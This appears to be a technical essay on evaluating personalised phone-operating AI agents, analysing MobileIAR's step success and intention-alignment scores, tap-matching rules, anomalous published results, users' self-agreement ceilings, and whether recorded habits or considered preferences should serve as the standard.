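MobileIAR allows only one user-aligned action per screen, even where Mei has no reason to prefer one action over another. On the noodle page, she happened to tap the plus sign, so MobileIAR counts an agent that taps "Add to basket" as failing to follow her.

Part of this problem comes from how a test compares taps. If a tap must match the exact recorded point, two taps on the same button can count as different actions. Leung and colleagues instead accepted any tap inside the box around the recorded element. This raised the success rates of five agents by between 6.9 and 11.5 percentage points, with no change to the labels. *ElderBench* accepts taps within 50 pixels of the recorded one, which is simpler but could accept a tap on a neighbouring button if the buttons are small.

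Neither rule helps with the plus sign and the "Add to basket" button, because they are separate elements. The direct check is to perform each action from the same screen and compare the resulting screens and basket contents. If they match, the two actions should share a label. Agents can also help find these cases, since two buttons with the same effect are good candidates for merging when agents split between them.

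Actions with different effects are harder to handle when the user doesn't mind which happens. Mei may pay from her wallet because that button is nearer. Choosing the card would take the money from a different place, so comparing the next screens won't show that she is indifferent. The label then records a preference she doesn't have, and an agent loses credit for choosing the card.

The August 2025 version of MobileIAR defines the label as the action "most" aligned with the user's intent, which implies that one action is always best. Allowing ties would be more accurate. After Mei finishes the task, a researcher could show her each step where she had a choice and ask whether each alternative would have been just as good, acceptable but worse, or unacceptable. Any alternative she rated just as good would count as correct, along with her own action. The label for the payment screen might then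 be "wallet or card", while the label for the home screen would still be only the blue app.

Asking these questions adds time to every recording, but they are needed only at steps where the alternatives differ in effect. In Mei's example, the noodle page and the basket need no questions. People may still invent a reason for whatever they did, so having them repeat a smaller number of choices would be a useful check on their answers. This check is especially important for MobileIAR because Wu and colleagues encouraged its annotators to show their preferences.

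### Screens that exist only on the user's path

Even with perfect labels, the recording limits the test, because all of Mei's later screens come from the blue app. An agent that taps the green app on the home screen gets credit for an acceptable action, but the next screenshot still shows the blue app. The test cannot show which restaurant the agent would have chosen in the green app, or whether it would have managed to order at all.

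The recorded screens also reveal Mei's choices. On the restaurant screen, the agent no longer needs to know that she prefers the blue app, and by the noodle page it doesn't need to know what she wants to eat either. An agent that has learned nothing about her can match many of her later actions because her earlier ones have narrowed the options. The record of previous actions can also reveal her preferences. In Im and colleagues' test, an agent that takes an acceptable alternative sees a history in which it took the default action instead. If the default is Mei's own action, that history gives the agent an example of her preferences during the task that is supposed to test whether it knows them.

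Returning the agent to the recorded path can also make it look more competent than it is. On AndroidWorld tasks with crowded screens, Im and colleagues found that human judges put the agent's live success at 17.36%, while the offline test with lists of acceptable actions gave 47.91% and even the single-path test gave 29.16%. Their explanation is that the offline tests put an agent that takes a longer route back on the shorter recorded one at the next step. There were only 16 such tasks, so the size of the gap is uncertain, but it is large enough to show that offline scores can be too high as well as too low. *A Comprehensive Survey of Agents for Computer Use* describes offline success as a lower bound on true success, which would be right if alternative paths were the only source of error.

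A simple check is to run a sample of the tasks live and see whether the agent still chooses as Mei would when its earlier actions affect the screens it sees. Doing this for every task would lose the low cost and repeatability of recorded screens.

Song, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *ColorBench*, take an in-between approach, joining screens from real phones into a graph in which each point is a screen and each link is an action that leads to another screen. Their 175 tasks each have at least two correct paths and several typical wrong ones. An agent that takes a wrong turn can go back and try again, and the test is still repeatable because the graph doesn't change. In such a graph, tapping the green app would open it.

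The extra work is in collecting more screens. Im and colleagues estimated that recording every valid path through their AndroidWorld tasks would take about 6,533 pages, compared with 991 for a single path with alternative actions listed at each step. A graph can share screens between tasks and leave out unlikely detours, which should reduce the total.

A test of preference would also need Mei's labels for the screens she never visited. Song and colleagues' graph contains correct paths, but it doesn't identify which one a particular person would take. Someone could show Mei the green app's restaurant list and ask what she would order there. Her answer may be reliable if she uses the app now and then, but if she has never opened it, she would be guessing, and the test would score the agent against that guess.

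## Computing the scores and reading the gap between them

With both labels in place, scoring an agent is mostly a matter of counting. Wu and colleagues compute three scores for MobileIAR. Let N be the number of steps in the test. At each step, call the agent's action *a*, the user-aligned action *u* and the accepted-action list *A*. Then:

Step success rate (SR) = steps where *a* matches an action in *A* / N

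Action-type accuracy (Type) = steps where *a* is the same kind of action as one in *A* / N

Intention alignment rate (IAR) = steps where *a* matches *u* / N

SR and Type show how well the agent operates the phone, while IAR shows how often it does what this user would do.

Suppose an agent goes through the five screens of Mei's lunch order. It taps the green app, scrolls down the list of restaurants, taps the plus sign on the noodle page, taps "Edit order" in the basket instead of "Checkout", and pays by credit card. Four of its five actions are on the accepted-action lists, so its SR is 80%. It chose an acceptable kind of action every time, so its Type is 100%. Only its tap on the plus sign matches what Mei would have done, so its IAR is 20%.

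### Deciding whether two taps match

An agent rarely taps the exact pixel that the user touched, so researchers need a rule for which taps count as the same. *On the Effects of Data Scale on UI Control Agents* (2024), which introduced AndroidControl, accepts any tap inside the box around the target, because Android activates a button wherever the finger lands within its bounds. Rawles and Li count two taps as the same if they are within 14% of the screen from each other, or if both fall within the same box after it is enlarged to 240% of its size. *OS-ATLAS* (2024) uses a distance of 14% of the screen's width, since test data do not always include the boxes.

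On a screen 1,080 pixels wide, 14% is about 151 pixels. If the rows on Mei's payment screen are 130 pixels high, the middle of the credit card row is 130 pixels from the middle of the wallet row, so an agent that taps the card gets credit for tapping the wallet. This doesn't change the agent's SR, because both taps are acceptable, but it raises its IAR by counting a match with Mei that never happened. A loose rule can therefore make the gap between SR and IAR look smaller than it is.

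*See, Think, Act* (2025) calls the 14% margin "overly permissive" for small on-off switches and uses 4% instead, or about 43 pixels on the same screen. It keeps 14% for ordinary agent tasks because they generally tolerate larger errors. The wider margin may be fine for measuring task completion, but a preference test often has to distinguish between adjacent options.

Requiring a click to land inside the labelled box can be too strict. For *Right Click, Wrong Box* (2026), reviewers examined clicks that 11 models had made outside the box. Their categories include clicks that hit the right button but miss a box drawn only around its icon, and clicks on a different control with the same function, such as the text beside a checkbox. If the box on Mei's payment screen covers only the small circle beside "Wallet", an agent that taps the word "Wallet" makes the same choice as Mei but is scored as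 a mismatch.

To measure preference, it would be better to work out which option each tap selects and compare the options. If the recording doesn't include enough layout information, the scorer can assign each tap to the nearest labelled option, so that a tap on the card can't also count as a tap on the wallet.

Other actions need matching rules too. Rawles and Li treat two scrolls as equal if they run along the same axis, so scrolling up can match scrolling down, whereas *OS-ATLAS* requires the same direction. *On the Effects of Data Scale on UI Control Agents* counts the phone's back command and a tap on the on-screen "Back" button as the same action. Yan and colleagues warn that their step score may count the system's back action and an app's back button as a mismatch. Treating them as the same makes more sense for IAR, because few users care which one they use.

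A single evaluation can also use more than one matching rule. *Latent World Action Model for GUI Agents* (2026) requires a tap inside the box for SR, but applies the 14% margin in a separate score for tap accuracy. Because the two scores can disagree about the same tap, reports should state the matching rule with each score.

### The order the scores must follow

Suppose the user's action is always on the accepted-action list. An agent that matches the user has then also matched something on the list, so every step that counts towards IAR counts towards SR. An agent that matches a listed action has also chosen the right kind of action, so every step that counts towards SR counts towards Type. All three scores divide by the same N, which gives:

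IAR ≤ SR ≤ Type

The second half of this holds even if the labels are poor, because a bad list distorts SR and Type but can't put SR above Type. The first half can fail wherever the list omits the user's own action, which is possible in the current version of MobileIAR. Both halves require all three scores to use the same matching rule, steps and agent outputs.

Wu and colleagues are only partly right to interpret the gap between SR and Type as a sign of how accurately the agent locates its targets. An agent that taps an advertisement when it should have tapped a restaurant has the right kind of action and the wrong target, but it may have tapped exactly what it intended to tap. They also take a small gap between IAR and SR to mean that the agent is close to realising its potential to follow the user, which is harder to defend.

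### What an average over all steps hides

In a hypothetical test of 100 steps, 70 have only one acceptable action, and the agent gets 56 of those right. The other 30 are choice steps, where the agent takes an acceptable action 24 times and the user's own action 9 times.

SR = (56 + 24) / 100 = 80%

IAR = (56 + 9) / 100 = 65%

The IAR of 65% overstates how often the agent chooses what the user would. The agent matched the user at only 9 of the 30 steps that offered a choice, and its other 56 matches came from steps that offered no choice.

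Even those nine matches could be luck. If each of the 24 steps had three acceptable options and the agent was equally likely to pick any of them, it would match the user eight times on average, and nine or more times in about 41% of such tests.

When the number of options varies, the expected number of chance matches is the sum of 1/k over the steps where the agent did something acceptable, where k is the number of options at each step. For 12 steps with two options and 12 with four, that is 6 + 3 = 9, the same number of matches the agent achieved. This estimate assumes that all options are equally likely, which is seldom true. If most people tap the first restaurant on the list, an agent that always does the same will beat the estimate without knowing anything about Mei.

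The gap between the scores comes entirely from the choice steps, provided the user's action is always on the list. At all other steps, matching the list and matching the user are the same thing. So:

SR − IAR = share of choice steps × (SR at choice steps − IAR at choice steps)

In the example, the gap is 0.30 × (80% − 30%), or 15 percentage points. If only 3% of the steps had offered a choice, the same behaviour at those steps would have produced a gap of only 1.5 points. A small gap may therefore mean only that the test contains few choices.

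It can also mean that the agent is bad at the choice steps. Here are the original agent and three others on the same 100 steps:

| Agent | Right at the 70 other steps | Acceptable at the 30 choice steps | User's own at the 30 choice steps | SR | IAR | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 56 | 24 | 9 | 80% | 65% | 15 points |
| Operates well, chooses at random | 70 | 24 | 8 | 94% | 78% | 16 points |
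| Mostly fails at choice steps | 56 | 3 | 1 | 59% | 57% | 2 points |
| Follows the user | 50 | 24 | 20 | 74% | 70% | 4 points |

The agent with the highest IAR matches the user no more often than expected by chance. The agent with the smallest gap has a gap near zero because it rarely takes an acceptable action when there is a choice. The agent that follows the user best has neither the highest IAR nor the smallest gap.

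Researchers should therefore report three counts for the choice steps alone: the total, the number where the agent did something acceptable, and the number where it did what the user would have done. Dividing the third count by the second is also useful. For the original agent, this gives 9 out of 24, or 37.5%, compared with 33.3% by chance. But the ratio covers only the steps the agent handled acceptably, which may be the easier ones. Two agents may also reach the same ratio on different steps, so it shouldn't replace the counts.

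*PSPA-BENCH* (Nie, Liu and colleagues, 2026) already reports preference separately. It represents each task as a graph with fixed nodes for steps that everyone needs, such as opening the app, and flexible nodes for steps that depend on preference, such as choosing a product category. It scores an agent once over all the nodes on its path and once over the flexible nodes alone. The agent with the best overall score completed 69.5% of all nodes and 62.1% of flexible nodes on the simplest tasks, and 46.8% and 43.5% on the most complex.

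The two scores have different denominators, so either can be larger. On the most complex tasks, for example, an agent called AppAgent completed 40.2% of the flexible nodes and 37.3% of all nodes.

Nie and colleagues' second score still doesn't quite test preference. Their example template specifies the product category and price range, so an agent can do well on such a request by following the instructions without knowing anything about the user. When several paths through the graph fit the agent's actions equally well, Nie and colleagues also choose the one with the most completed flexible nodes, which will sometimes overstate the agent's performance. MobileIAR's labels would allow a stricter version, since they show both what the user did and whether an alternative existed.

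### What MobileIAR's agents scored

Wu and colleagues tested ten agents without giving them any information about the user. The table shows each agent's score as a percentage and the year its model came out. In the names, "7B" and "8B" mean seven and eight billion parameters, which is small for a model of this kind.

| Agent | English SR | English Type | English IAR | Chinese SR | Chinese Type | Chinese IAR |
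|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OS-Atlas-7B-Pro (2024) | 39.81 | 74.40 | 40.61 | 42.41 | 74.48 | 32.15 |
| UI-TARS-7B-SFT (2025) | 40.35 | 65.61 | 38.43 | 44.40 | 74.02 | 36.66 |
| UI-TARS-7B-DPO (2025) | 42.16 | 71.84 | 33.10 | 44.33 | 70.50 | 36.86 |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B (2025) | 41.18 | 72.95 | 34.17 | 46.96 | 73.69 | 40.29 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B (2025) | 15.91 | 14.13 | 8.99 | 18.57 | 21.85 | 17.01 |
| GUI-Owl-7B (2025) | 43.32 | 82.62 | 38.21 | 40.92 | 68.35 | 34.17 |
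| Qwen3-VL-8B (2025) | 42.43 | 75.90 | 37.47 | 37.81 | 63.55 | 30.63 |
| GPT-4o (2024) | 36.88 | 76.79 | 30.76 | 37.15 | 78.00 | 31.06 |
| GLM-4v (2024) | 6.43 | 56.35 | 2.56 | 4.91 | 76.61 | 3.28 |
| Qwen-VL-max (2024) | 17.96 | 81.09 | 16.08 | 21.70 | 84.68 | 15.20 |

These results come from older, mostly small models, so they are weak evidence of what an agent could do at the end of 2026. The seven newer agents that Ning and colleagues tested in October 2026 met between 77.5% and 91.6% of the criteria for carrying out operations, but between 54.4% and 69.4% of the criteria for getting the user's details right. Those figures come from live tasks, so they can't be compared directly with SR and IAR. Ning and colleagues also tried specialised phone-operating models, but couldn't compare them meaningfully on personalization because they often produced invalid actions or couldn't take in enough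 context. The same problem affects MobileIAR, where no unaided agent reached an SR of 50%.

For English-speaking users, UI-TARS-1.5-7B had an SR of 41.18 and an IAR of 34.17. If the user's action was always on the list, about 83% of the agent's acceptable actions were also the user's own. The agent knew nothing about the user, so most of these matches probably come from steps with only one sensible action, along with some popular choices and luck.

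GLM-4v had one of the smallest gaps, 1.63 points for Chinese-speaking users, because it got less than 5% of steps right. Qwen-VL-max usually chose the right kind of action but then missed the target. Wu and colleagues gave Qwen-VL-max, GPT-4o and GLM-4v a separate text-recognition model to locate things on the screen because these three could not predict coordinates themselves. A low IAR for an agent like this doesn't show that it failed to predict the user's preference, since it may have chosen Mei's noodle shop but tapped something else.

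The gap between the scores can't be larger than the share of steps that have an acceptable alternative to the user's action. The largest gap for Chinese-speaking users is 10.26 points, for OS-Atlas-7B-Pro. If the labels are right, at least a tenth of the steps for these users have such an alternative, and the true share could be much higher.

IAR can also rank agents differently from SR. For English-speaking users, UI-TARS-7B-DPO scored 1.81 points higher than UI-TARS-7B-SFT on SR but 5.33 points lower on IAR. This isn't enough evidence to conclude that either model suits its users better, because the English recordings come from only four annotators and the two models are almost level on both scores for Chinese-speaking users.

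Size makes a much larger difference. *ColorAgent* (2025) includes IAR scores for four sizes of Qwen2.5-VL on MobileIAR, alongside a separate method that does use the user's history:

| Model size, in billions of parameters | IAR (%) |
|---|---|
| 3 | 12.07 |
| 7 | 15.30 |
| 32 | 37.32 |
| 72 | 53.75 |

The largest model is better at operating phones, which raises IAR at every step where the user's action is the only acceptable one. It may also be better at predicting what people in general would choose. But it is probably no better than the smallest model at predicting how these users differ from other people.

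*ColorAgent* also reports results for the same models on VeriOS-Bench, which tests how agents handle untrustworthy situations and gives them no record of a user. Across the ten models tested without *ColorAgent*'s own methods, the correlation between IAR and the VeriOS-Bench score is about 0.93. Ten models are a small sample, and several are closely related, but a score meant to measure how well an agent follows a particular person should not correlate this strongly with a test that includes no information about one.

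### Scores that break the order

Two results in the main table are impossible if the scores follow their definitions and the user's action is always on the list. For English-speaking users, OS-Atlas-7B-Pro has an IAR of 40.61, 0.80 points above its SR. Qwen2.5-VL-7B has an SR of 15.91, 1.78 points above its Type.

The order also breaks when agents receive the user's history. OS-Atlas-7B-Pro's IAR again exceeds its SR for English-speaking users (47.99 vs. 47.72), and Qwen2.5-VL-7B's IAR exceeds its SR for Chinese-speaking users (40.74 vs. 38.91). Wu and colleagues state that the order always holds and do not explain the exceptions.

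A typing mistake in one cell is unlikely to explain the odd figures, because they agree with the gains from adding history that Wu and colleagues print beside the scores. For OS-Atlas-7B-Pro, for instance, the score is 47.99 with history and 40.61 without it, which matches the printed gain of 7.38. Random variation between runs is also unlikely, because they used a setting that makes a model give the same output every time. The scores could still have come from different versions of the data or the code.

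IAR could exceed SR because the list of acceptable actions sometimes omits the user's own action. For OS-Atlas-7B-Pro, the agent would have to take the user's action when the list omits it on at least 0.80% of English steps. That share would have to be larger if the agent ever took an acceptable action that wasn't the user's, since each of those steps narrows the gap. The virtual users' rewritten requests might make omissions more common if the lists fit only the original wording.

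However, all ten agents had the same labels, and the other nine have English IARs between 1.88 and 9.06 points below their SRs. For bad lists to explain its English scores, OS-Atlas-7B-Pro would need to have chosen far more of the missing actions than the others did, or far fewer of the acceptable alternatives. It also has the widest gap for Chinese-speaking users. A problem in how the researchers processed this model's English results seems at least as likely an explanation.

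The scores might use different matching rules. If a tap must be within 14% of the screen for IAR but inside a box for SR, the same tap can match the user's action and still miss the list.

IAR could also come out higher than SR even when every label is correct, if SR is averaged over steps and IAR over tasks. Yan and colleagues calculate the success rate within each task and then average over tasks, so a short task counts as much as a long one. Suppose an agent matches the user at both steps of a two-step task, and in an eight-step task takes four acceptable actions, three of them the user's own. SR over all steps is 6 out of 10, or 60%, but IAR averaged over tasks is (100% + 37.5%) / 2, or about 69%.

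Missing actions cannot explain why Qwen2.5-VL-7B has an SR above its Type, because both scores use the same list. Its Type is also suspiciously low. It chose the right kind of action at only 14.13% of English steps, while GLM-4v did so at 56.35% despite succeeding at far fewer steps. Perhaps the scoring program could not read many of the Qwen model's answers. If it counted these as failures for Type but left them out of SR, it must have left out at least 11% of the steps to produce the published figures.

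Alternatively, the program may have translated action names for only one of the two scores. Wu and colleagues call a scroll "SWIPE" in their instructions to Qwen2.5-VL-7B and "SCROLL" in those to OS-Atlas-7B-Pro. A program that compared the names directly for Type would mark a correct swipe as the wrong kind of action, even if it accepted the same swipe for SR.

Publishing every agent's action at every step, with a mark for each of the three scores, would settle the matter. Anyone could then find the steps that earned credit for IAR but not for SR, or for SR but not for Type, and look at the screens. OS-Atlas's IAR of 40.61 deserves this check first because it is the highest that any unaided agent achieved for English-speaking users.

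## How far users agree with themselves

An agent reaches an IAR of 100% only if it matches every choice the user made on the day of the recording, and the user might not do that either. If Mei ordered lunch again two weeks later from the same screens, she might pick the spicy chicken instead. Her self-agreement rate is how often she makes the same choice when given the same request and screen again. If it is below 100%, even an excellent agent will miss some of the recorded choices.

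### The ceiling on a match

Suppose Mei picks the noodles with probability 0.7 and the chicken with probability 0.3, and each day's choice is independent of the last. Two of her own choices agree if both are noodles or both are chicken:

Self-agreement = 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.49 + 0.09 = 58%

An agent that always orders noodles matches Mei's choice 70% of the time. If no information available to the agent predicts when she will order chicken, no agent can do better. Mei matches her own earlier choices less often than this because her choices vary on both occasions.

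Evaluators commonly allow for human inconsistency by dividing an agent's score by the user's self-agreement rate. Here that gives 0.70 / 0.58 = 1.21. The agent has only learned Mei's favourite dish, but this score could be misread as showing that it knows her better than she knows herself. An agent that imitated her variety by ordering chicken at random 30% of the time would match her less often, at 58%, and get a normalized score of exactly 1.

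The ceiling for a whole test is higher because many steps offer no choice. If 30 of a test's 100 steps are choice steps, each with a ceiling of 70%, the highest expected IAR is (70 + 21) / 100 = 91%.

Researchers observe how often people agree with themselves, but they don't know the underlying probabilities. If repeated choices are independent, the ceiling lies between the self-agreement rate and its square root. For a rate of 58%, that is between 58% and 76%. With two options per step, the upper limit falls to 70%, but the ceiling could still be as low as 58%. This would be the case if Mei always made the same choice at 16 of 100 steps and picked either option with equal probability at the other 84. On average, she would agree with herself at 16 + 42 = 58 steps, and the best agent would also match her at 58.

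Having the user choose a third time at each step does not help tell these cases apart, because all three choices match 37% of the time in both. With four choices per step, the choices split evenly at about 26% of steps if every step is 70/30, and at about 32% if most are coin tosses. It takes many steps to detect such a small difference, so it is usually more honest to report the range.

Repeats can also improve the label. If Mei makes each choice three times and the label is whichever dish she picked most often, the agent that always orders noodles matches the label 78% of the time instead of 70%. *Has Automated Essay Scoring Reached Sufficient Accuracy?* (2026) makes a similar point about marking essays. In one of its simulations, agreement between noisy human scores was 0.683 on a scale where 1 is perfect, but a machine compared with the average human score could reach up to 0.901.

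### What repeat studies have found

Researchers who build recommender systems, which suggest films or products, faced this problem long before mobile-use agents existed. Amatriain, Pujol and Oliver (2009), in *I Like It... I Like It Not*, evaluated the noise in users' ratings. Later that year, at the RecSys conference, they and Nava Tintarev described this noise as large enough to affect the accuracy of predictions, and proposed having users rate items again to reduce it before computing recommendations.

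The best-known recent example is *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024), which simulated 1,052 US adults. An AI interviewer talked to each person for about two hours. The participants then answered a long social survey and a personality questionnaire, and played economic games for real money. Two weeks later they repeated everything except the interview. A language model received each person's interview and predicted their first set of answers.

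Park and colleagues originally reported as their headline result that the simulations reproduced people's survey answers 85% as accurately as the people did themselves. They have since revised the study with a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, and now give the raw figures first, with the normalized scores moved to the supplementary materials. Participants repeated 79.5% of their survey answers. The simulation matched 69.4% of participants' answers when it had the interview, and 72.8% when it also had the person's answers to other survey questions.

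This is an improvement because the normalized scores had the problem described above. For example, the older GPT-4o simulation was 97% accurate on whether a participant's mother had worked while they were growing up, which gave it a normalized score of 1.05. For the survey as a whole, the square-root rule puts the highest possible accuracy between 79.5% and about 89%. The newer simulation's accuracy of 72.8% is therefore between 82% and 92% of the maximum. Dividing by self-agreement gives only the higher figure, 92%.

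The order of averaging and dividing matters too. On the personality questionnaire, the average correlation between simulation and participant was 0.86, and between a participant's two attempts it was 0.95. Dividing the first by the second gives 0.91, but the published normalized score is 1.00, probably because Park and colleagues divided for each person before averaging, so a few people with erratic answers could raise the average a lot.

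People's consistency depends heavily on what they are choosing. Among 200 of the participants, the share of identical answers was 80% on the survey, 58% on the personality items and 53% in the economic games. The games are closest to using a phone because people's decisions had consequences. But most of the games let players choose from a range of amounts, which makes an exact repeat less likely than when choosing between two delivery apps.

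In *Twin-2K-500* (Toubia, Gui and colleagues, 2025), 2,058 people answered 88 questions twice, two to four weeks apart. Forty of the questions asked whether they would buy a product at a given price. Average consistency was 81.72%, but this figure gives partial credit for close answers and averages over 17 tasks, with all the purchases counted as one task, so it can't be used as a self-agreement rate for lunch orders.

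Others have used this dataset to study "digital twins", which are language models that imitate particular people. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) supplements accuracy with correlations, which show whether a twin's predictions track the differences between people. Adding correlations can change the conclusion about how well a twin works. In *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026), the twins closely reproduced a well-known effect of wording on the group's choices, but their predictions had almost no correlation with individual responses after adjustment. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) compares twins with their human counterparts on new questions. According to Park and colleagues, those twins were barely better when given a person's full set of answers than when given only demographic details. The participants had answered the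 original questions fairly consistently, so human inconsistency probably doesn't fully explain why the personal answers helped so little.

### No mobile benchmark has a proper repeat

The published descriptions of the main mobile benchmarks don't mention asking users to make their choices a second time. Wu and colleagues collected each MobileIAR trajectory once, so nobody knows what IAR a perfect agent would get. Nie and colleagues come close in PSPA-Bench, where a user's profile defines a probability distribution over the instructions the user might give, but the distribution doesn't describe how the user's choice might vary when the instruction stays the same.

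Yang and colleagues came closest to measuring a self-agreement rate in an analysis for FingerTip 20K. They took one record from each of 40 intent categories and compared its action sequence with the sequence for the most similar intent from the same user, from another user in the same age group, and from a user in a different age group. Sequences from the same user were more alike than those from users in different age groups. However, the same user's two requests were only similar, and the screens had changed between them. A user who orders noodles on Monday and dumplings on Thursday will make different taps even if she is perfectly consistent.

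*Can Agents Work for Everyone?* (2026) identifies the same limitation from the agent's side. Because tasks and screens vary together in FingerTip, the data can't show whether an agent completes the same request reliably for different users. It proposes keeping the instruction fixed and varying the content of the screen. This measures the agent's consistency, but a test of users' self-agreement would need to hold the user, request and screen constant.

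### How to run a repeat test

Most of the repeated steps should be choice steps where the options have different effects. If Mei presses the only checkout button twice, her self-agreement rate goes up, but we learn nothing about her taste. A few such steps are still worth including because disagreements there are probably slips, and their frequency gives a rough error rate.

To test whether a user makes the same choice twice, researchers need to show the same prices, list order and preselected payment method both times, since defaults and rankings can change what people tap. Live apps change too often for this, so researchers would need saved screens or a working copy of the app.

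Two weeks is a reasonable compromise for the delay. After ten minutes, Mei may remember her first answer and repeat it to seem consistent, and after a year her tastes may have changed. Park and colleagues found some support for a two-week delay. On 108 of the 131 survey questions they compared, their participants were more consistent than members of a national panel who had answered at two-year intervals, as one would expect if opinions drift slowly.

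A repeat test for one person gives only a rough estimate. If Mei repeats 40 choice steps and agrees with herself at 58% of them, the 95% margin of error is about 15 percentage points. Reducing it to five points takes about 375 steps. Nine users, as in MobileIAR's first round, could provide these steps by repeating 42 each, although they would need somewhat more if each person's choices are correlated.

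When Mei's two choices differ, the researchers need to know why.

Researchers can show the user both of her choices straight afterwards and ask whether either was a mistake. If she meant to tap noodles but hit chicken, for example, they should correct the label.

**Variety.** Some people choose a dish because they didn't have it yesterday. If Mei's 70/30 choices were independent, consecutive lunches would differ 42% of the time. If she never had chicken twice in a row, they would differ 60% of the time, even though she would order each dish as often as before. Researchers can look for this pattern in the order of her past choices, or repeat the test after different meals. Someone who strictly alternates between two dishes never repeats yesterday's choice, but an agent that can see yesterday's order could predict the next one every time.

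Mei's choices may differ because her circumstances have changed. She may want soup when it is cold or something cheap at the end of the month. The researchers should record the time, the weather, who she is with and her budget at each attempt, then check whether her choices agree more often when these match. Asking her what had changed would also help.

The remaining variation is unexplained, and its size depends on what the researchers held constant. *Accuracy of Noise Ceiling Estimators for Brain Scores* (2026), which concerns models that predict brain activity, defines the reproducible part of a response as whatever can be predicted from the conditions fixed within a trial. By that standard, Mei could have a self-agreement rate of 58% across all lunches and 90% across lunches on cold Mondays. An agent given the date and the weather has a higher ceiling than one given only the screen, so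 researchers who publish a self-agreement rate should list the conditions they held constant.

The same paper finds that differences between subjects make common estimates of the ceiling too low. Using agreement between users to avoid collecting repeats from each user would therefore be risky. Mei and her colleague may order different lunches from each other every day even though each is entirely consistent.

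### Scoring probabilities instead of taps

Another way to deal with inconsistent users is to have the agent state how likely each option is. The Brier score is a standard measure of how accurate such predictions are. With two options, it is the squared difference between the probability the agent gave one option and the outcome, which is 1 if the user chose that option and 0 if not. Lower scores are better.

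If an agent gives the noodles a probability of *q*, its average score for Mei is:

0.7 × (1 − *q*)² + 0.3 × *q*²

This is lowest when *q* is 0.7, so the agent does best by stating her true probabilities. The table compares four agents.

| Agent | Matches Mei | Match rate / self-agreement | Average Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certain of noodles, orders noodles | 70% | 1.21 | 0.30 |
| 70% sure of noodles, orders noodles | 70% | 1.21 | 0.21 |
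| 70% sure of noodles, orders noodles 70% of the time | 58% | 1.00 | 0.21 |
| 50% sure of each, orders at random | 50% | 0.86 | 0.25 |

The first two agents order the same lunches, so IAR can't distinguish them, but the second estimates much more accurately how much Mei's choices vary. This matters if the agent uses its confidence to decide whether to check with her before ordering. The Brier score ranks the overconfident agent below the one with no information about her preferences. That seems harsh, since the overconfident agent correctly identified her favourite dish, and it is a good reason to report both kinds of score.

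A Brier score is hard to interpret alone because even the best possible agent gets 0.21 here. Researchers often convert it into a skill score, which is 1 minus the agent's score divided by a baseline score. If the 50/50 agent is the baseline, an agent that knows Mei's probabilities perfectly has a skill score of only 1 − 0.21 / 0.25 = 0.16. A small skill score can therefore mean good predictions.

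Park and colleagues tried this with 200 participants. Their baseline always predicted the spread of answers in the whole sample. The skill score was 0.03 for simulations given only demographic details, 0.21 for those given the interview and 0.28 for those given the interview and survey answers. The stated probabilities were well calibrated (answers given a 70% chance were right about 70% of the time) in all three cases, so good calibration didn't require knowing much about the individual.

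The main difficulty with a phone agent is getting meaningful probabilities. Most agents output a single action, and a percentage that a model writes when asked may have little to do with how it picks its next tap. Researchers could instead run the agent many times on the same screen and count its choices, but this measures the agent's own variability. When run twice, Park and colleagues' newer simulations gave the same survey answer about 95% of the time, while the people they imitated repeated their answers 80% of the time, so probabilities based on repeated runs would have been far too overconfident.

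### When the usual choice is the wrong standard

A user can have a high self-agreement rate on choices they are unhappy with, because the rate only measures how consistently they repeat a choice. Suppose Mei opens a shopping app every night, buys something small and regrets it in the morning. Her behaviour is very consistent, and an agent that copied it would get an excellent IAR.

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) analyses the problem of inferring what users want from what they do on online platforms. In its example, a party guest has eaten nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. The host could conclude that the guest loves chips and refill the bowl, but the guest may be hoping that someone takes it away. If the bowl had held salad, refilling it would probably be right. The host can't tell from the amount eaten whether the guest wants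 more.

Their model divides a user into an impulsive self and a considered self. After each post or video, the considered self wants more with probability *q*, so the user wants 1 / (1 − *q*) items on average. The impulsive self continues with probability *p* after each item, whether or not the considered self has had enough, which adds an average of *p* / (1 − *p*) unwanted items. If both probabilities are 0.8, the user wants five items on average and consumes nine. A platform that measures enjoyment by consumption will then offer more of whatever keeps people consuming, even if its only aim is to please them.

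IAR depends on the same assumption, since it treats what users did as the standard for what an agent should do. There is still a good case for predicting behaviour. Anyone can check a recorded tap, while a considered preference has to come from an interview or somebody's judgement. If Mei tells a researcher that she wants to eat salad, she may be describing the person she would like to be, and may cancel the salad when the agent orders it. Relying on considered preferences also risks paternalism, because a developer who thinks noodles are unhealthy could present that opinion as Mei's deeper wish. Kleinberg and colleagues treat the considered self's preferences as the real ones, but this is a modelling choice, and someone could reasonably value a few impulsive pleasures.

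The case for serving considered preferences is stronger for an agent than for a video feed. When Mei shops by hand, she passes several screens where she could change her mind. An agent that completes the purchase for her removes those chances. Its purchases may also enter the history it later uses to predict her, which would make the habit look even more like a preference. And an agent doesn't get tired or tempted at midnight, so training it to act as if it did would be a waste.

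For most steps, the two standards probably agree. Mei has no reason to regret her mild noodles or her choice of wallet. To find the kinds of choice where the standards differ, Kleinberg and colleagues suggest using a small amount of survey data to check whether people who spend longer on a platform report being happier with it, and how much of that time they regret. In a benchmark, researchers could sample each user's choices from every area and ask the user a day later, "Would you want an agent to do this for you again?" If Mei says yes to nearly all her lunches, her recorded lunches can serve as the standard. If she says no to half of her late-night purchases, those steps need a separate label for what she endorses.

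Reducing regret can't be the only aim, however. As Kleinberg and colleagues point out, people who avoid a platform completely have no regretted use of it. Similarly, an agent that never bought anything would make no regretted purchases, but it would be useless.

Choices made in a hurry need a slightly different check. Mei may accept an expensive delivery option because her meeting starts in two minutes, and be content with that. Researchers could show her the same screen again when she has plenty of time. If she then picks the cheaper option, the agent should learn to consider how rushed she is when deciding which choice to copy.

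Researchers should also measure how consistent users' considered preferences are. Mei might disown her midnight shopping on Monday morning and defend it on Friday, so researchers should ask her the same question again after two weeks, just as they would retest which action she taps. If her considered answers are less stable than her behaviour, the case for using them as the standard is weaker.

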